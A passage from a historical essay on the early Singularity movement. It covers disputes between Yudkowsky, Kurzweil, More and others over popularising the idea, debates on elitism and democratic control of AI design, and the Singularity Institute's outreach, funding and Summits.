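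In this model better computers do speed up the discovery of still better ones, but only enough to keep progress on the same curve, as Yudkowsky had said. The equations don't change when the researchers themselves become machines. Yudkowsky pointed to a timeline of Kurzweil's in which $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain and, ten years later, that of a thousand. That is ten doublings in ten years, no faster than the rate Kurzweil reported for 2002. In Yudkowsky's calculation for Andreessen, the first doubling after machines match people takes eighteen months, the next takes nine, the one after that four and a half, and so on. He had called that calculation implausible, but he plainly expected some break in the curve, which Kurzweil did not show.

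In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had told writers to leave the feedback loop out of articles for beginners, so he could hardly object to Kurzweil merely for omitting it. By his own rule, though, a graph that contradicts the loop is different from an article that doesn't mention it, because a beginner who later learns about the loop can add it to what the article taught but would have to discard the graph.

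Yudkowsky still judged that Kurzweil was probably doing more good than harm, with a "safe, sanitized, comparatively unalarming" idea that might lead people to the real one. He seems to have had no objection to benefiting from that idea, but he would not help spread it. He thought it "attractive but untrue", so repeating it would be dishonest for him, though not for Kurzweil, who believed it.

### Passive believers

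Yudkowsky's claim that Kurzweil could not accept any human influence on the singularity was too strong. In the February exchange, More had worried about what he called "Passive Singularitarians", people who treat the singularity as a form of salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. He already knew advocates of extreme longevity who apparently did not exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil agreed. He wrote that technology might go badly wrong on the way to the singularity, and added, "We do need to keep our eye on the ethical ball."

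In the same reply, however, Kurzweil described halting technological progress as "essentially impossible" and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river. He also expected scientists to have reverse-engineered the brain by 2029, an estimate he called conservative. According to More, people were most likely to be passive when they expected the singularity at a particular time and as the inevitable result of other people's work. Kurzweil gave readers both the date and the inevitability, along with a warning not to be passive. More's own estimate, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, gave them no particular date to wait for.

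More was uneasy about Vinge as well as Kurzweil. Vinge had written of throwing away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", which seemed to More close to promising a "Future Rapture". So the sudden version that Yudkowsky wanted to protect carried the same danger as the gradual one he disliked, and the professor of chicken-breeding who nearly retired in 1997 had been reading Yudkowsky.

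### Who owned the word

In his 2002 message, Yudkowsky was also claiming authority. He wrote that Kurzweil's idea only looked like the real one, which Vinge had created and which was "preserved here", meaning on SL4. A critic who says that a populariser has distorted an idea needs an original to compare it with. Anyone who accepts the critic as keeper of that original also gives him the right to correct everyone else.

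The Singularity had no single original definition to stay true to. Finney had told Yudkowsky in 1996 that the Extropians used the word in different ways. In 2002, More listed three meanings: a limit to prediction, a takeover by runaway AI, and a rapid but continuous "surge" into a posthuman era. He expected the surge, and Kurzweil found that compatible with his own curves. More had been publishing on transhumanism since Yudkowsky was a child, so there were insiders on both sides of the dispute. Even Vinge had accepted in the chat that there were several definitions.

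Yudkowsky had also switched roles. In 1996, as the populariser, he told Finney that qualifications didn't belong in an introduction. By 2002 he had a qualification of his own, and he blamed Kurzweil for finding it too complicated for television. That doesn't make him wrong about Kurzweil, but his complaint was much stronger as a disagreement about AI than as a defence of the true meaning of "Singularity". Whether machine researchers would break the curve is a factual question, and someone who had read only Kurzweil would not know it was in dispute.

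Nearly all the proponents could have accepted a short version of the idea, Vinge's pared-down position of 1998 that superhuman intelligence looked achievable and would make progress harder to understand. It included no date, curve or promise, and it needed no caveats. Hanson had been disappointed by how little it committed Vinge to, and an editor would probably have felt the same. The proponents disputed most of the details that made the idea exciting enough to print.

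Popular accounts continued to mix the meanings. In 2001, Kurzweil described the singularity for Edge as a merger of human and machine intelligence. *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005) begins with machines that match human intelligence and then far surpass it. This is closer to Good's and Vinge's accounts than Yudkowsky's criticism would suggest. Yet the introduction to *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview in the transhumanist magazine h+, presents his singularity as an overall trend of exponential growth. In *Thought Experiments* (Asimov's Science Fiction, 2005), the interviewer called Vinge the idea's most articulate spokesman within science fiction, but explained it partly through the steadily better value of microprocessors, with progress doubling every eighteen months, then every twelve, then every ten. The interviewer wasn't sure whether the singularity was a technical belief system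 or a spiritual one.

The confusion spoiled a 2008 interview between Yudkowsky and the science writer John Horgan. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalls that it went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. When he interviewed him again some years later, he asked how their visions differed, and Yudkowsky listed eleven points. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could date AI by Moore's law, as he himself had done for Andreessen in 1996, because AI was a software problem. He didn't expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging people with machines, and compared the idea to building a robotic exoskeleton for a horse when a car would still be faster. He thought good outcomes would take hard work, and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times by default. His last point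 was that "Singularity" had become "a suitcase word" stuffed with incompatible meanings, and that he had stopped using it.

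## Who should be told, and who was being elitist?

The people who argued over how to simplify the singularity all assumed that they understood something the public did not. They could be accused of elitism for explaining the idea to "laypeople", which can seem condescending because it treats listeners as people who need correcting, or for declining to explain it, which can seem to help a few people decide the future for everybody else.

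People on the lists also used the word "elitism" more loosely. On 2 January 2000 a newcomer to the Extropians list, who had been following an exchange about politics between Robert Owen and Yudkowsky, complained of "rampant elitism" in the messages. The newcomer was objecting to the list's tone, and was also alarmed that Greg Burch, a lawyer and vice president of the Extropy Institute, planned to create a website listing groups that might threaten the transhumanist agenda.

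Burch replied the next day that "elitism" could mean either intending something for a small, highly qualified group or shutting people out. He accepted "elite" in a harmless sense, because he thought only a tiny minority of humanity had absorbed the values of the Enlightenment and that transhumanists were a minority within it. "Vanguard" might have suited them too, he wrote, if the Bolsheviks had not spoiled the word. But a small group of early believers stops being harmless in Burch's sense once it starts acting on behalf of people who have never heard of it.

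### Talking down to people

The closest first-hand statement of the worry about condescension comes from a September 2000 discussion of how to reach the masses. Yudkowsky told the Extropians never to condescend to an audience, because a writer who did would lose the empathy needed to communicate and be left with only "a few lifeless tricks of propaganda". Joe Dees agreed that the masses were individuals, but suggested winning over their leaders, since "the herdish followers" would then go along.

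Adrian Tymes answered Dees and Yudkowsky by asking how the subscribers could tell when they were being condescending. They did know more than most people, and he wondered how they could share this knowledge without rubbing it in. He also objected that appealing to leaders would show that the subscribers regarded everyone else as "sheeple". As a partial solution, he suggested giving the leaders something they could "regurgitate to the masses", to show that the group wanted to tell everyone and was only being efficient. This would make the approach look better, but the group would still be talking only to the leaders.

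Tymes, reasonably, did not conclude that they should stop explaining. A doctor can know more medicine than a patient without being insulting, but it is insulting to assume that a patient who refuses treatment can't have understood, or to choose words to get a signature rather than to inform. By that standard, much of the memetic engineering of 1996 was condescending even when its tone was friendly.

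That December, in a thread on "the 'stupid' masses", Yudkowsky said that apathetic people only lacked a cause worth fighting for and would be "up and marching in a flash" if they had one. J. de Lyser told him that somebody else could easily replace their cause with another, but neither considered that these people might have their own views about which cause to support.

By July 2002 Yudkowsky had a more respectful answer. When Harvey Newstrom doubted that people who weren't already persuaded could be, Yudkowsky told him that anyone wondering how to persuade "the masses" was unlikely to succeed. Yudkowsky wanted to show the rest of humanity what was going on "so that they can help out", and accepted that some would choose not to. He wrote that a crusader naturally identifies with everyone else, though he wouldn't necessarily call himself a competent crusader.

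This leaves listeners free to refuse, but it does not invite them to change the plan. In the same message Yudkowsky said he was happy for anybody to do the work leading up to the singularity, except the "last mile". He wanted people who understood the singularity and its moral responsibilities to do that part.

### Leaving out "the average guy"

Two and a half years earlier, in the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had admitted that leaving "the average guy" out of "humanity's victory" raised an ethical question, but he called it "somewhat moot" because everyone would find out eventually.

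This does not settle the dispute, because people who find out eventually may find out too late to do anything, and Yudkowsky hoped to reach the singularity before it became a matter of public policy. The *Plan* favored sharing the benefits widely, since Yudkowsky thought most Singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as much of humanity as possible. But the public would get information last and have no part in the main decisions.

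The *Plan*'s most democratic-sounding line, "It's Their Planet Too", comes from a passage about fundraising. Yudkowsky was counting on rich donors, but he also wanted the institute to accept small gifts, partly because it should be "as easy as possible to get involved". He suggested telling donors what their money had bought, such as a computer for a particular project. He also wanted the institute to publish its accounts and everyone's salary. Outsiders could have learned a good deal about the institute and contributed to it, but they would have had no vote.

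Yudkowsky did not want the institute's board to have much say either. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the self-improving AI is almost ready to run and the engineers tell the directors. Some directors are funders who thought the singularity sounded cool but never adjusted to it emotionally. They lose their nerve, or meddle in the design and demand unworkable rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots.

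Yudkowsky asked who should decide how to program the final AI, and answered, "Well, me, of course." He then said more seriously that it should be whoever knew the most about the AI, and that one of his lifelong ambitions was to find a replacement for himself. He trusted such a person not to do anything "blatantly suicidal", which was enough for him.

### Were the deepest choices engineering questions?

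Yudkowsky justified this by claiming that decisions on the deep policy questions about the singularity "cannot be made politically" because these are ultimately engineering questions. He argued, roughly, that the AI's design determines how the singularity turns out, that a badly chosen instruction could be disastrous, and that only people who understand the design can tell a workable instruction from an unworkable one. Any board, electorate or government with power over the design would include people who don't understand it and would want to interfere because so much is at stake. He concluded that the decision should stay with the engineers who would make it if little were at stake.

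He also argued that once politics was let in, there would be no clear place to stop it. If a democracy of Singularitarians could design the AI's goals, he saw no reason why the board or the government could not, or why every television commentator should not second-guess them. He rejected even a "planetary plebiscite", because he thought a voting system just gives power to whoever decides who the voters are.

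This is partly right, because a majority vote cannot make an unworkable design work. But engineers who know how much weight a bridge will bear do not necessarily know whether a town should have one, or whose houses to knock down for it. They can tell the town which of its wishes are impossible and what it would have to give up for the others, but the town still has to choose among the possible ones.

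An example in the *Plan*'s appendix shows the gap. Yudkowsky compares two actions by their chances of leading to a singularity or to "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. One action gives a 50% chance of a singularity and a 30% chance of nanowar, and the other gives 45% and 20%. His method is to multiply each outcome's probability by its value, add the results and choose the action with the higher total.

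Let S be the value of a singularity and N the harm of a nanowar, and count every other outcome as zero. The first action is worth 0.50S − 0.30N and the second 0.45S − 0.20N, so the first is better only if S is more than twice N. Two engineers could agree on all four probabilities and still choose differently, because one thinks a singularity would be three times as good as a nanowar would be bad and the other thinks the benefit and harm would be equal. Engineering might supply the probabilities, but not the ratio of S to N. Yudkowsky said he never did the arithmetic directly, but anyone weighing the same risks by judgement needs some view of that ratio.

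The *Plan* contains other choices of this kind. Yudkowsky worried that a board might stop work on AI and concentrate on uploading human minds. He thought this would be a mistake, because he expected nanotechnology to arrive long before uploading. Choosing between AI and uploading involves the technical question of timing, but also the nontechnical question of how much risk people should run for the sake of one kind of future or another.

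Yudkowsky could avoid the objection by saying that the engineers would not choose the final goal, because he wanted the AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". If any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right goal, the public would have nothing to vote on. But that premise is a claim about ethics, and skill at programming doesn't give anyone special authority on it. The people whose lives depended on the claim might also have wanted to hear the arguments against it before anyone ran the program.

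Yudkowsky's fear of political interference is harder to answer. Even if the public has a right to choose the goal, a legislature might choose so badly that everyone would be better off if it had never tried. As a compromise, elected politicians could set the aim and leave the details to specialists, as governments do when they give a central bank an inflation target. But then somebody outside the project would need the power to set the aim. Yudkowsky wrote that, in his experience, power was something that other people used "to screw up your life", and he wanted to minimise such power, including his own as a future director.

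He proposed to protect the engineers by letting them leave. The code would be open, and their contracts would let them resign together and join or start another institute, taking useful records with them. This would limit what a foolish board could do, but it would not stop foolish engineers, who could leave even if the board was right.

### Hibbard's challenge

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific computing at the University of Wisconsin, challenged the institute on this point in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which he sent to SL4 and another AI mailing list. He argued that the institute had failed to see how important politics was to making AI safe. The documents he criticised were written after the *Plan* and said that any regulations Congress produced would probably be "completely unworkable". The institute relied instead on the most advanced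 projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to deal with the safety problems.

Hibbard thought this relied on the wrong people. Researchers might have the ideas, but the most powerful machines would be $5 billion computers belonging to corporations and governments, not the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. The owners would give these machines their own values, namely profit or political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force such organisations to protect everyone's interests, through an agency that monitored AI and enforced rules, much as governments regulate cars and household chemicals. He also complained that the institute left crucial terms such as "good" and "valid" for programmers or the AI to define, so a rich owner could define them to suit itself.

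This is a serious weakness in the *Plan*'s argument, which assumes that whoever understands the AI will be free to choose its goals. If Hibbard was right about ownership, taking the decision away from voters would probably give it to the engineers' employer rather than to the engineers. Being able to resign would not help the engineers much, because their employer would still own the computer.

On 29 May Yudkowsky replied on SL4 that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that democracy gave people only an illusion of infallibility. He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard later added a paragraph to his critique accusing the institute of contempt for the democratic process, "based on contempt for the general public". He linked to messages from Yudkowsky and another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, and said the debate reminded him of arguing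 with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky's point about ignorance is a fair reply to Hibbard's hope for good regulation. Someone can doubt the competence of Congress without despising the public. But the point about ignorance also applies to researchers, who may not understand how little they know either. At the institute's request, Hibbard drafted an enforceable regulation. The institute also produced a new theory that an AI's goals should be based on humanity's collective wishes. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called this theory an improvement but said it still discounted politics before the singularity.

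Hibbard came closest to accusing the insiders of deciding for everyone. He did not accuse them of secrecy, and the institute had put the documents he criticised on the web. Ordinary people could have read them and still had no influence on the result, so explaining the singularity would not by itself have answered his criticism.

Some subscribers doubted that a vote could control AI even if everyone respected it. In June 2002, in an Extropians thread called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?", one subscriber said he would trust nobody "who goes on two legs" to build a runaway AI. Another replied that he seemed to think a majority vote could make every dangerous AI disappear, in which case people might as well vote to ban all threats to humanity's existence. The point about enforcement is reasonable, but it would also count against laws on nuclear materials, which governments have to police after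 passing them.

### Goertzel and the people left behind

Goertzel (2000), an earlier critic, was more worried about how the insiders regarded everyone else. In *The Extropian Creed*, he described the Extropians as libertarian transhumanists, most of whom wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He admired their courage and found their writings fascinating, but thought their politics left out compassion.

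His most striking evidence was a 1993 exchange between Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom the Extropians admired, and the writer Mark Dery. Dery asked about the social and economic effects of the robots Moravec expected. Moravec said these were "largely irrelevant", because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of the history of life, and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over. Dery said he would not equate extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of the economic ladder, and Moravec replied that he would.

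If the fate of human beings doesn't matter, as Moravec suggested, nobody needs to ask them what they want. But this was one man's view, and Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Goertzel also quoted Max More, who hoped that the superior beings of the future would "exude benevolence". Goertzel was troubled by how little the Extropians said about how the benefits would reach everyone else, though he found the libertarian case that they would plausible but wrong. His friend Sasha Chislenko, who was unfailingly kind and generous in person, had once told him, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who couldn't pay should suffocate.

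Some years before writing the essay, Goertzel suggested on the Extropians list that compassion might be an ethical universal. He got some abuse and some passionate replies in the manner of Ayn Rand, the novelist of radical individualism, and then the subscribers returned to their earlier discussion. At the time the list was free for only thirty days, and he chose not to pay after that.

In 2000, Goertzel concluded that people should read the Extropians but vigorously oppose their mixture of technology and uncompassionate politics. He thought it fortunate that they were a fringe transhumanist group with little chance of imposing their ideas. Two years later, he defended Kurzweil for explaining the singularity to the public. These views were consistent because he objected to the Extropians' politics, not to the technology.

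### The democratic transhumanists

Other transhumanists wanted to change the movement's politics from inside. The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, called in its declaration for forums where people could rationally debate what to do, and for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. James Hughes, a sociologist and democratic socialist who later ran the association, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone. In his version of transhumanism, voters would help decide what the technology was for.

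In his essay "The Politics of Transhumanism", which he posted to the Extropians, Hughes argued that the singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action. He wrote that it would elevate "the techno-savvy elite" and probably wipe out everybody else. On 6 January 2002 Yudkowsky asked what Hughes thought the Singularity Institute was doing, "knitting sweaters?" He said that the institute's literature contradicted the claim about the elite, and that the rare people who hoped to save only themselves found little support. He also objected to Hughes using the singularity to attack the Extropians, since its supporters included progressives such as Broderick and Goertzel.

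Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about motives, because the institute plainly did want to benefit everyone. He was less convincing on collective action. Hughes was writing about politics, in which people who disagree have to reach a decision that binds them all. A dozen people working together on an AI are acting collectively, but not in that sense, and the *Plan* had deliberately kept the main decision out of politics.

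The association did not persuade all the guests at its 2007 conference in Chicago. Kurzweil said there that people sometimes ask whether "we" are going to allow AI, and added, "I don't recall when we voted that there would be an internet." Marvin Minsky said that ordinary citizens wouldn't know what to do with eternal life. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who had helped to found a life-extension group, called Minsky's view crabby and elitist. He defended Kurzweil, arguing that the internet had been inevitable, though activists could still influence the details.

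### Carrico's accusation

Anissimov spent part of that autumn arguing with Dale Carrico, a rhetoric teacher who blogged about technology and democracy. Carrico described talk of superintelligence, nanotechnological abundance and immortality as "superlative". In *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing*, published on 24 October, Carrico (2007) argued that such talk lends itself to "elite technocratic solutions", makes people vulnerable to hype and groupthink, and helps those who already have power. He thought that even sincere democrats could weaken democracy by talking this way, but did not claim that every transhumanist opposed it. He said that he usually took Anissimov's word that Anissimov was a sincere democrat.

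Anissimov asked who Carrico would be to question the result if a majority decided to fund Yudkowsky's kind of AI and Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. Carrico answered that he would be a citizen with a right to free speech. He defined democracy as people having a say in the public decisions that affect them, and accepting a result did not require him to stop arguing. Anissimov replied that he had meant only that a democrat must respect the outcome. He pointed out that the transhumanists were lobbying the public, which did not suggest that they planned to bypass democratic politics. If a society rejected these technologies altogether, he said, that would be "another legitimate decision".

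This is a good reply to Carrico, and it concedes much more to the public than the *Plan* did. But in the same comment, Anissimov said of self-improving AI that he hoped "not too many people take it seriously", because more projects would make a rogue AI more likely. He therefore wanted widespread public support for advanced AI without too much interest in its most important form. Citizens can't give informed approval to something its advocates hope they won't take seriously. Anissimov was probably thinking of programmers rather than voters, but a public campaign reaches both.

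A commenter calling himself "Utilitarian" identified the underlying disagreement in response to another of Carrico's posts, *The Superlative Summary* (2007). He agreed that nanotechnology enthusiasts paid too little attention to politics, but he thought part of Carrico's complaint was really that they valued democracy for its results rather than for its own sake. He also called Carrico's definition problematic.

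Yudkowsky's case against Congress is strong only if democracy is valuable for its results. Someone who thinks people have a right to a say in their future can accept that legislators are ignorant and still object to leaving them out. Even someone who cares only about results has to compare Congress with the likely alternative, and Hibbard's rich corporation may be worse than either Congress or Yudkowsky's careful engineer.

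### The deficit model

People who study science communication use the term "deficit model" for the belief that the public doubts scientists because it knows too little. In this model, experts should supply the missing knowledge, and people will become more favourable as they learn. Critics of the belief gave it this name.

The model has some truth in it, but not much. In 2008 the sociologist Nick Allum and three colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable towards it. Another case suggests that experts can have deficits of their own. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the problem to last about three weeks because their scientists had assumed that the soil would bind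 the caesium, as clay does. But grass could still absorb it from the peaty soil of the hills, and restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew about hill sheep. The farmers had good reasons to distrust the experts that a leaflet on radiation would not have removed.

Cases like this persuaded many researchers that experts should listen as well as explain. In February 2000, a few weeks after Yudkowsky announced the *Plan*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords recommended direct dialogue with the public on science. Such dialogue can give experts facts they lack. It can also show which risks people are willing to take and whom they trust to manage them, which are not technical questions.

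A proposal from September 2001 fits the deficit model best among the early proposals for publicising the singularity. In an Extropians thread on "practical extropy", a subscriber proposed to "educate and inform the general public" about the benefits of accelerating technology and to calm fears of intelligent robots. The physicist Stephen Hawking had recently warned that machines might take over, and the subscriber wanted "responsible extropians" to provide more reasonable views. Hawking was an odd target because he did not lack scientific knowledge. Goertzel's remark about "fear and uncomprehension" is also close to the deficit model. Moore wanted to give people an outlook more than facts, but also thought they lacked something.

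stdnt428 (2000), in *Extropian PR*, called for an "Extropian Meme Machine" and pointed to the effective publicity of "extreme christians". This was communication in one direction, but the writer wanted to make more people aware and active and did not say that ignorance made them hostile.

The *Plan* fits the model least well, even though it used one-way publicity throughout. Yudkowsky didn't believe that more information would make people more favourable to the idea. He expected sudden exposure to all of it to send some readers "screaming into the night". His shock scale implied that the public lacked composure more than knowledge. This view was more realistic about fear, but it gave him no better reason to listen to objections, because he could treat them as symptoms of shock.

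Richard Jones, a physicist who directed a British research project on controlling matter with software, said in the comments on Carrico's post that public-engagement exercises had found fairly strong support for nanotechnology with practical aims such as better medicine. The reaction to the "superlative" version was "not generally, in my experience, very positive". His experience was mostly European and concerned nanotechnology rather than AI, but it suggests that people can want part of a technology and reject the future that its enthusiasts attach to it. He wanted scientists to meet "the democratically expressed aspirations of society", and complained that he kept having to deny that the future was bound to be transhumanist.

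The subscribers could have asked such questions on a small scale. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky listed people whose reactions the movement needed to worry about, including televangelists, teenagers, the urban poor and "truck drivers who've lost their jobs". An unemployed truck driver could not have helped design the AI, but might have had useful views on who should own it and what people would live on. Asking would have been worthwhile only if someone was prepared to act on the answers. Yudkowsky's engineers could leave with the code if their own board overruled them, so they would also have been free to ignore what a truck driver told them.

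## Did public explanation bring in researchers and money?

Supporters of publicity expected books and conferences to bring in both the engineers whom Yudkowsky wanted to protect from outsiders and the money to pay them. The Singularity Institute spent much of its first 13 years on publicity, and by the end of 2013 it was receiving more than $1 million a year in donations. It still had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, who had been there since the beginning.

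### Staff, income and donors

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, wrote in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that from 2000 to 2004 the institute was just Yudkowsky doing early research. It began to grow in 2004, and by 2006 most of its work was outreach. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 to 2009, with starting an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, moving the institute to the San Francisco Bay Area and winning the support of Peter Thiel, an investor and PayPal co-founder.

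Thiel's money came before the publicity it helped pay for. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopaedia article, the institute finished a $200,000 fundraising drive in February 2006, in which Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. The money was for new staff and the first Summit, which took place that May. Donations rose sharply from 2006, mainly because of a few rich people. In 2007 Thiel and two others together gave about $323,000. Yudkowsky had correctly predicted in the *Plan* that a few Silicon Valley millionaires would provide most of the money.

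In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff. Karnofsky (2011) recorded four full-time employees, paid $36,000 to $80,000 a year, and a number of fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36% to 50% of its income.

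The table shows figures from the institute's later tax filings, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. They come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, published by the news organisation ProPublica.

| Year | Donations and grants | Income from programmes | Sales of assets | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | none | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | none | $956,000 |
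| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $702,000 |

Donations rose by 76% in three years, but much of the growth depended on one donor. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) mentions a one-time gift of about $525,000 in 2013. Without it, that year's donations would have been about $804,000, less than in 2012. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that funding grew by about 75% from 2012 to 2013, but warned that the institute had changed too much for a fair comparison. The filings show growth of 32%.

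### A thousand people in a hall

The Summits were the institute's largest attempt to reach a general audience. The first, at Stanford University in May 2006, drew about 1,300 people, with Kurzweil as the main speaker. Emerson (2007) told SL4 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that tickets cost only $50 because the organisers wanted a large audience in order to "raise awareness and understanding". Even a thousand tickets would have covered only about half of the roughly $102,000 the institute reported spending on the event.

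Later Summits cost much more to attend but did not draw larger crowds. When the conference moved to New York in 2009, Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees and a price of $498 for the weekend. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put usual attendance at about 1,000. By then the main Summit was making a small profit, though an extra Summit in Salt Lake City in 2011 apparently lost money. *Singularity Institute Summit in Salt Lake City* (2011), an attendee's account, attributes the low turnout partly to poor publicity.

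The speakers were well known, but many of them had little to do with superhuman machines. The 2010 programme included the magician James Randi and Irene Pepperberg, a scientist known for her work with a talking parrot. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker spoke in 2012. Such speakers attract an audience, but the people who come to hear them may not go on to work on AI.

The organisers thought they had gained contacts, press coverage and money. In the 2011 plan they described the institute as a "networking center" for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, and listed coverage in TIME, Wired and The New York Times. That December the Singularity Institute (2011) announced that the year's Summit had raised over $300,000. About a third came from tickets, a third from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the rest from other donors who gave during or soon after the conference.

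The Summit should not get credit for all of that. Tallinn was already a donor in February 2011, when the institute's staff told Karnofsky about him. They said he had spent several days searching the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found nobody. He then spoke at the October Summit and gave about $100,000. He and some of the other donors might have given the same amounts without a conference, since regular supporters often wait for an occasion to give.

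Karnofsky told the institute's staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with them, for example by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. He accepted many of its most controversial views himself, but withheld his support because he had seen no achievements showing that it had the right team.

### Going back to basics

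Yudkowsky had meanwhile begun writing for a different audience. In November 2006 he started a long series of essays on reasoning, later called the Sequences, at Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. The essays moved to a new community site, LessWrong, in 2009. Most were about how people form beliefs and make decisions, and readers had to work through a great many to reach the arguments about AI.

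He told the mathematician John Baez in 2011 that he had spent several years trying to interest people in his project, an effort he compared to beating his head against a wall. He then decided he needed to start again and teach the basics that his advanced arguments depended on. He joked that saving the world through AI research couldn't compete with a Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens unless the audience knew about things like scope insensitivity.

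Scope insensitivity is the tendency to ignore the size of a problem. In one well-known experiment, people were willing to pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000. Someone who judges causes this way will not be moved by the claim that AI could affect everyone who will ever live, because to them "everyone" feels much like a few thousand people. Yudkowsky hoped that readers who learned to notice this mistake would weigh his argument differently.

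He told Baez that since he had begun explaining the basics, the institute had been "growing at a better clip and attracting more interesting people". He was well placed to judge the newcomers, but the essays, the first Summit and the first large donations all date from 2006, so it is unclear from the institute's growth after that year which of them caused it. Thiel's matching gift came nine months before the first essay.

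The outreach section of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, from 2014, provides better evidence. When Muehlhauser saw someone do something useful for the institute for the first time, such as giving money or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to their first contact. The most common first contact was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry has a scientific education. The Sequences came second.

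Muehlhauser's explanation was that in the institute's early years, Yudkowsky had appealed directly to people about AI and had mostly reached those interested in future technology, whose answers to basic arguments resembled free association. The essays and the novel attracted people who wanted to reason better, and they were more likely, he wrote, to do something useful when they later heard the case about AI. MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014) fits this explanation. It describes an anonymous supporter who was convinced mainly by discussions on LessWrong and looked at the institute's papers afterwards as a check.

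He also used the idea of *inferential distance*, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion. Yudkowsky's shock levels had suggested that people needed time to become comfortable with the singularity, whereas Muehlhauser thought they needed arguments they had not yet heard. His view resembles the deficit model, but the missing knowledge was about reasoning in general, and a reader could learn it and still reject the conclusion.

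Muehlhauser surveyed only people who had helped, so his survey could not show how likely each kind of outreach was to bring in help. If, for example, 500,000 people read the novel and 50 of them did something useful, while 5,000 went to a Summit and 10 did, the novel would be the most common first contact among helpers, but each person at the Summit would have been 20 times as likely to help. To compare the two, he would have needed to know how many people each had reached and how much staff time each had taken, including the time Yudkowsky spent writing the novel while on the institute's payroll.

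The novel also makes it harder to conclude that a small, serious audience was the better choice. It was popular fiction, and in 2013 the institute gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. Yudkowsky could reach a general audience as long as he started with something other than the singularity.

Muehlhauser was less fair to direct explanation. In 2013 his colleagues gave six talks about controlling superhuman AI. One was to about 50 people at a meeting of effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of the audience later donated. He knew of no new support from the other five talks, at Stanford, Oxford and three technology companies, and counted this as some evidence against such talks. But he guessed that those five audiences totalled about 145 people, too few to expect even one helpful recruit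 at Yudkowsky's old estimate of one per 1,000 readers.

The Visiting Fellows programme, the most intensive method, brought very few people. Those who interested the institute came to live and work with its staff for a few months. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits it with creating the local LessWrong community in the Bay Area, which produced staff members and supporters. The fellows had usually first heard of the institute some other way.

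### The meeting with Thiel

The most important consequence of the Summits may have been Thiel's investment in another organisation, DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company in London with Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at the San Francisco Summit in August 2010. They intended to build a machine with general intelligence, a goal few investors then took seriously. Thiel became one of their first backers. In January 2014 Google bought the company, reportedly for more than $400 million.

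Hassabis has described the meeting in public several times. In his account, he and Legg wanted to speak at the Summit largely because it would bring them close to Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, talked to him about chess rather than the company, and this led to a proper meeting. The story flatters Hassabis and he told it years later, but it is first-hand, and the programme confirms that he and Legg were at the Summit.

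Those who favoured explaining the singularity to the public can claim some of the credit. Legg said in 2023 that he had formed his beliefs about the timing of human-level AI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He is the sort of unknown recruit a popular book might reach. But he had also worked for Goertzel's company Webmind, so he might have come to similar views without reading Kurzweil.

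The Summit itself made a narrower contribution by introducing Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. The two founders already believed in general AI, and Thiel had been paying for work on it for at least four years. The 800 or so people in the audience had little to do with the introduction. A private dinner could have served the same purpose, though the founders of an unknown company might have found it harder to get invited to one.

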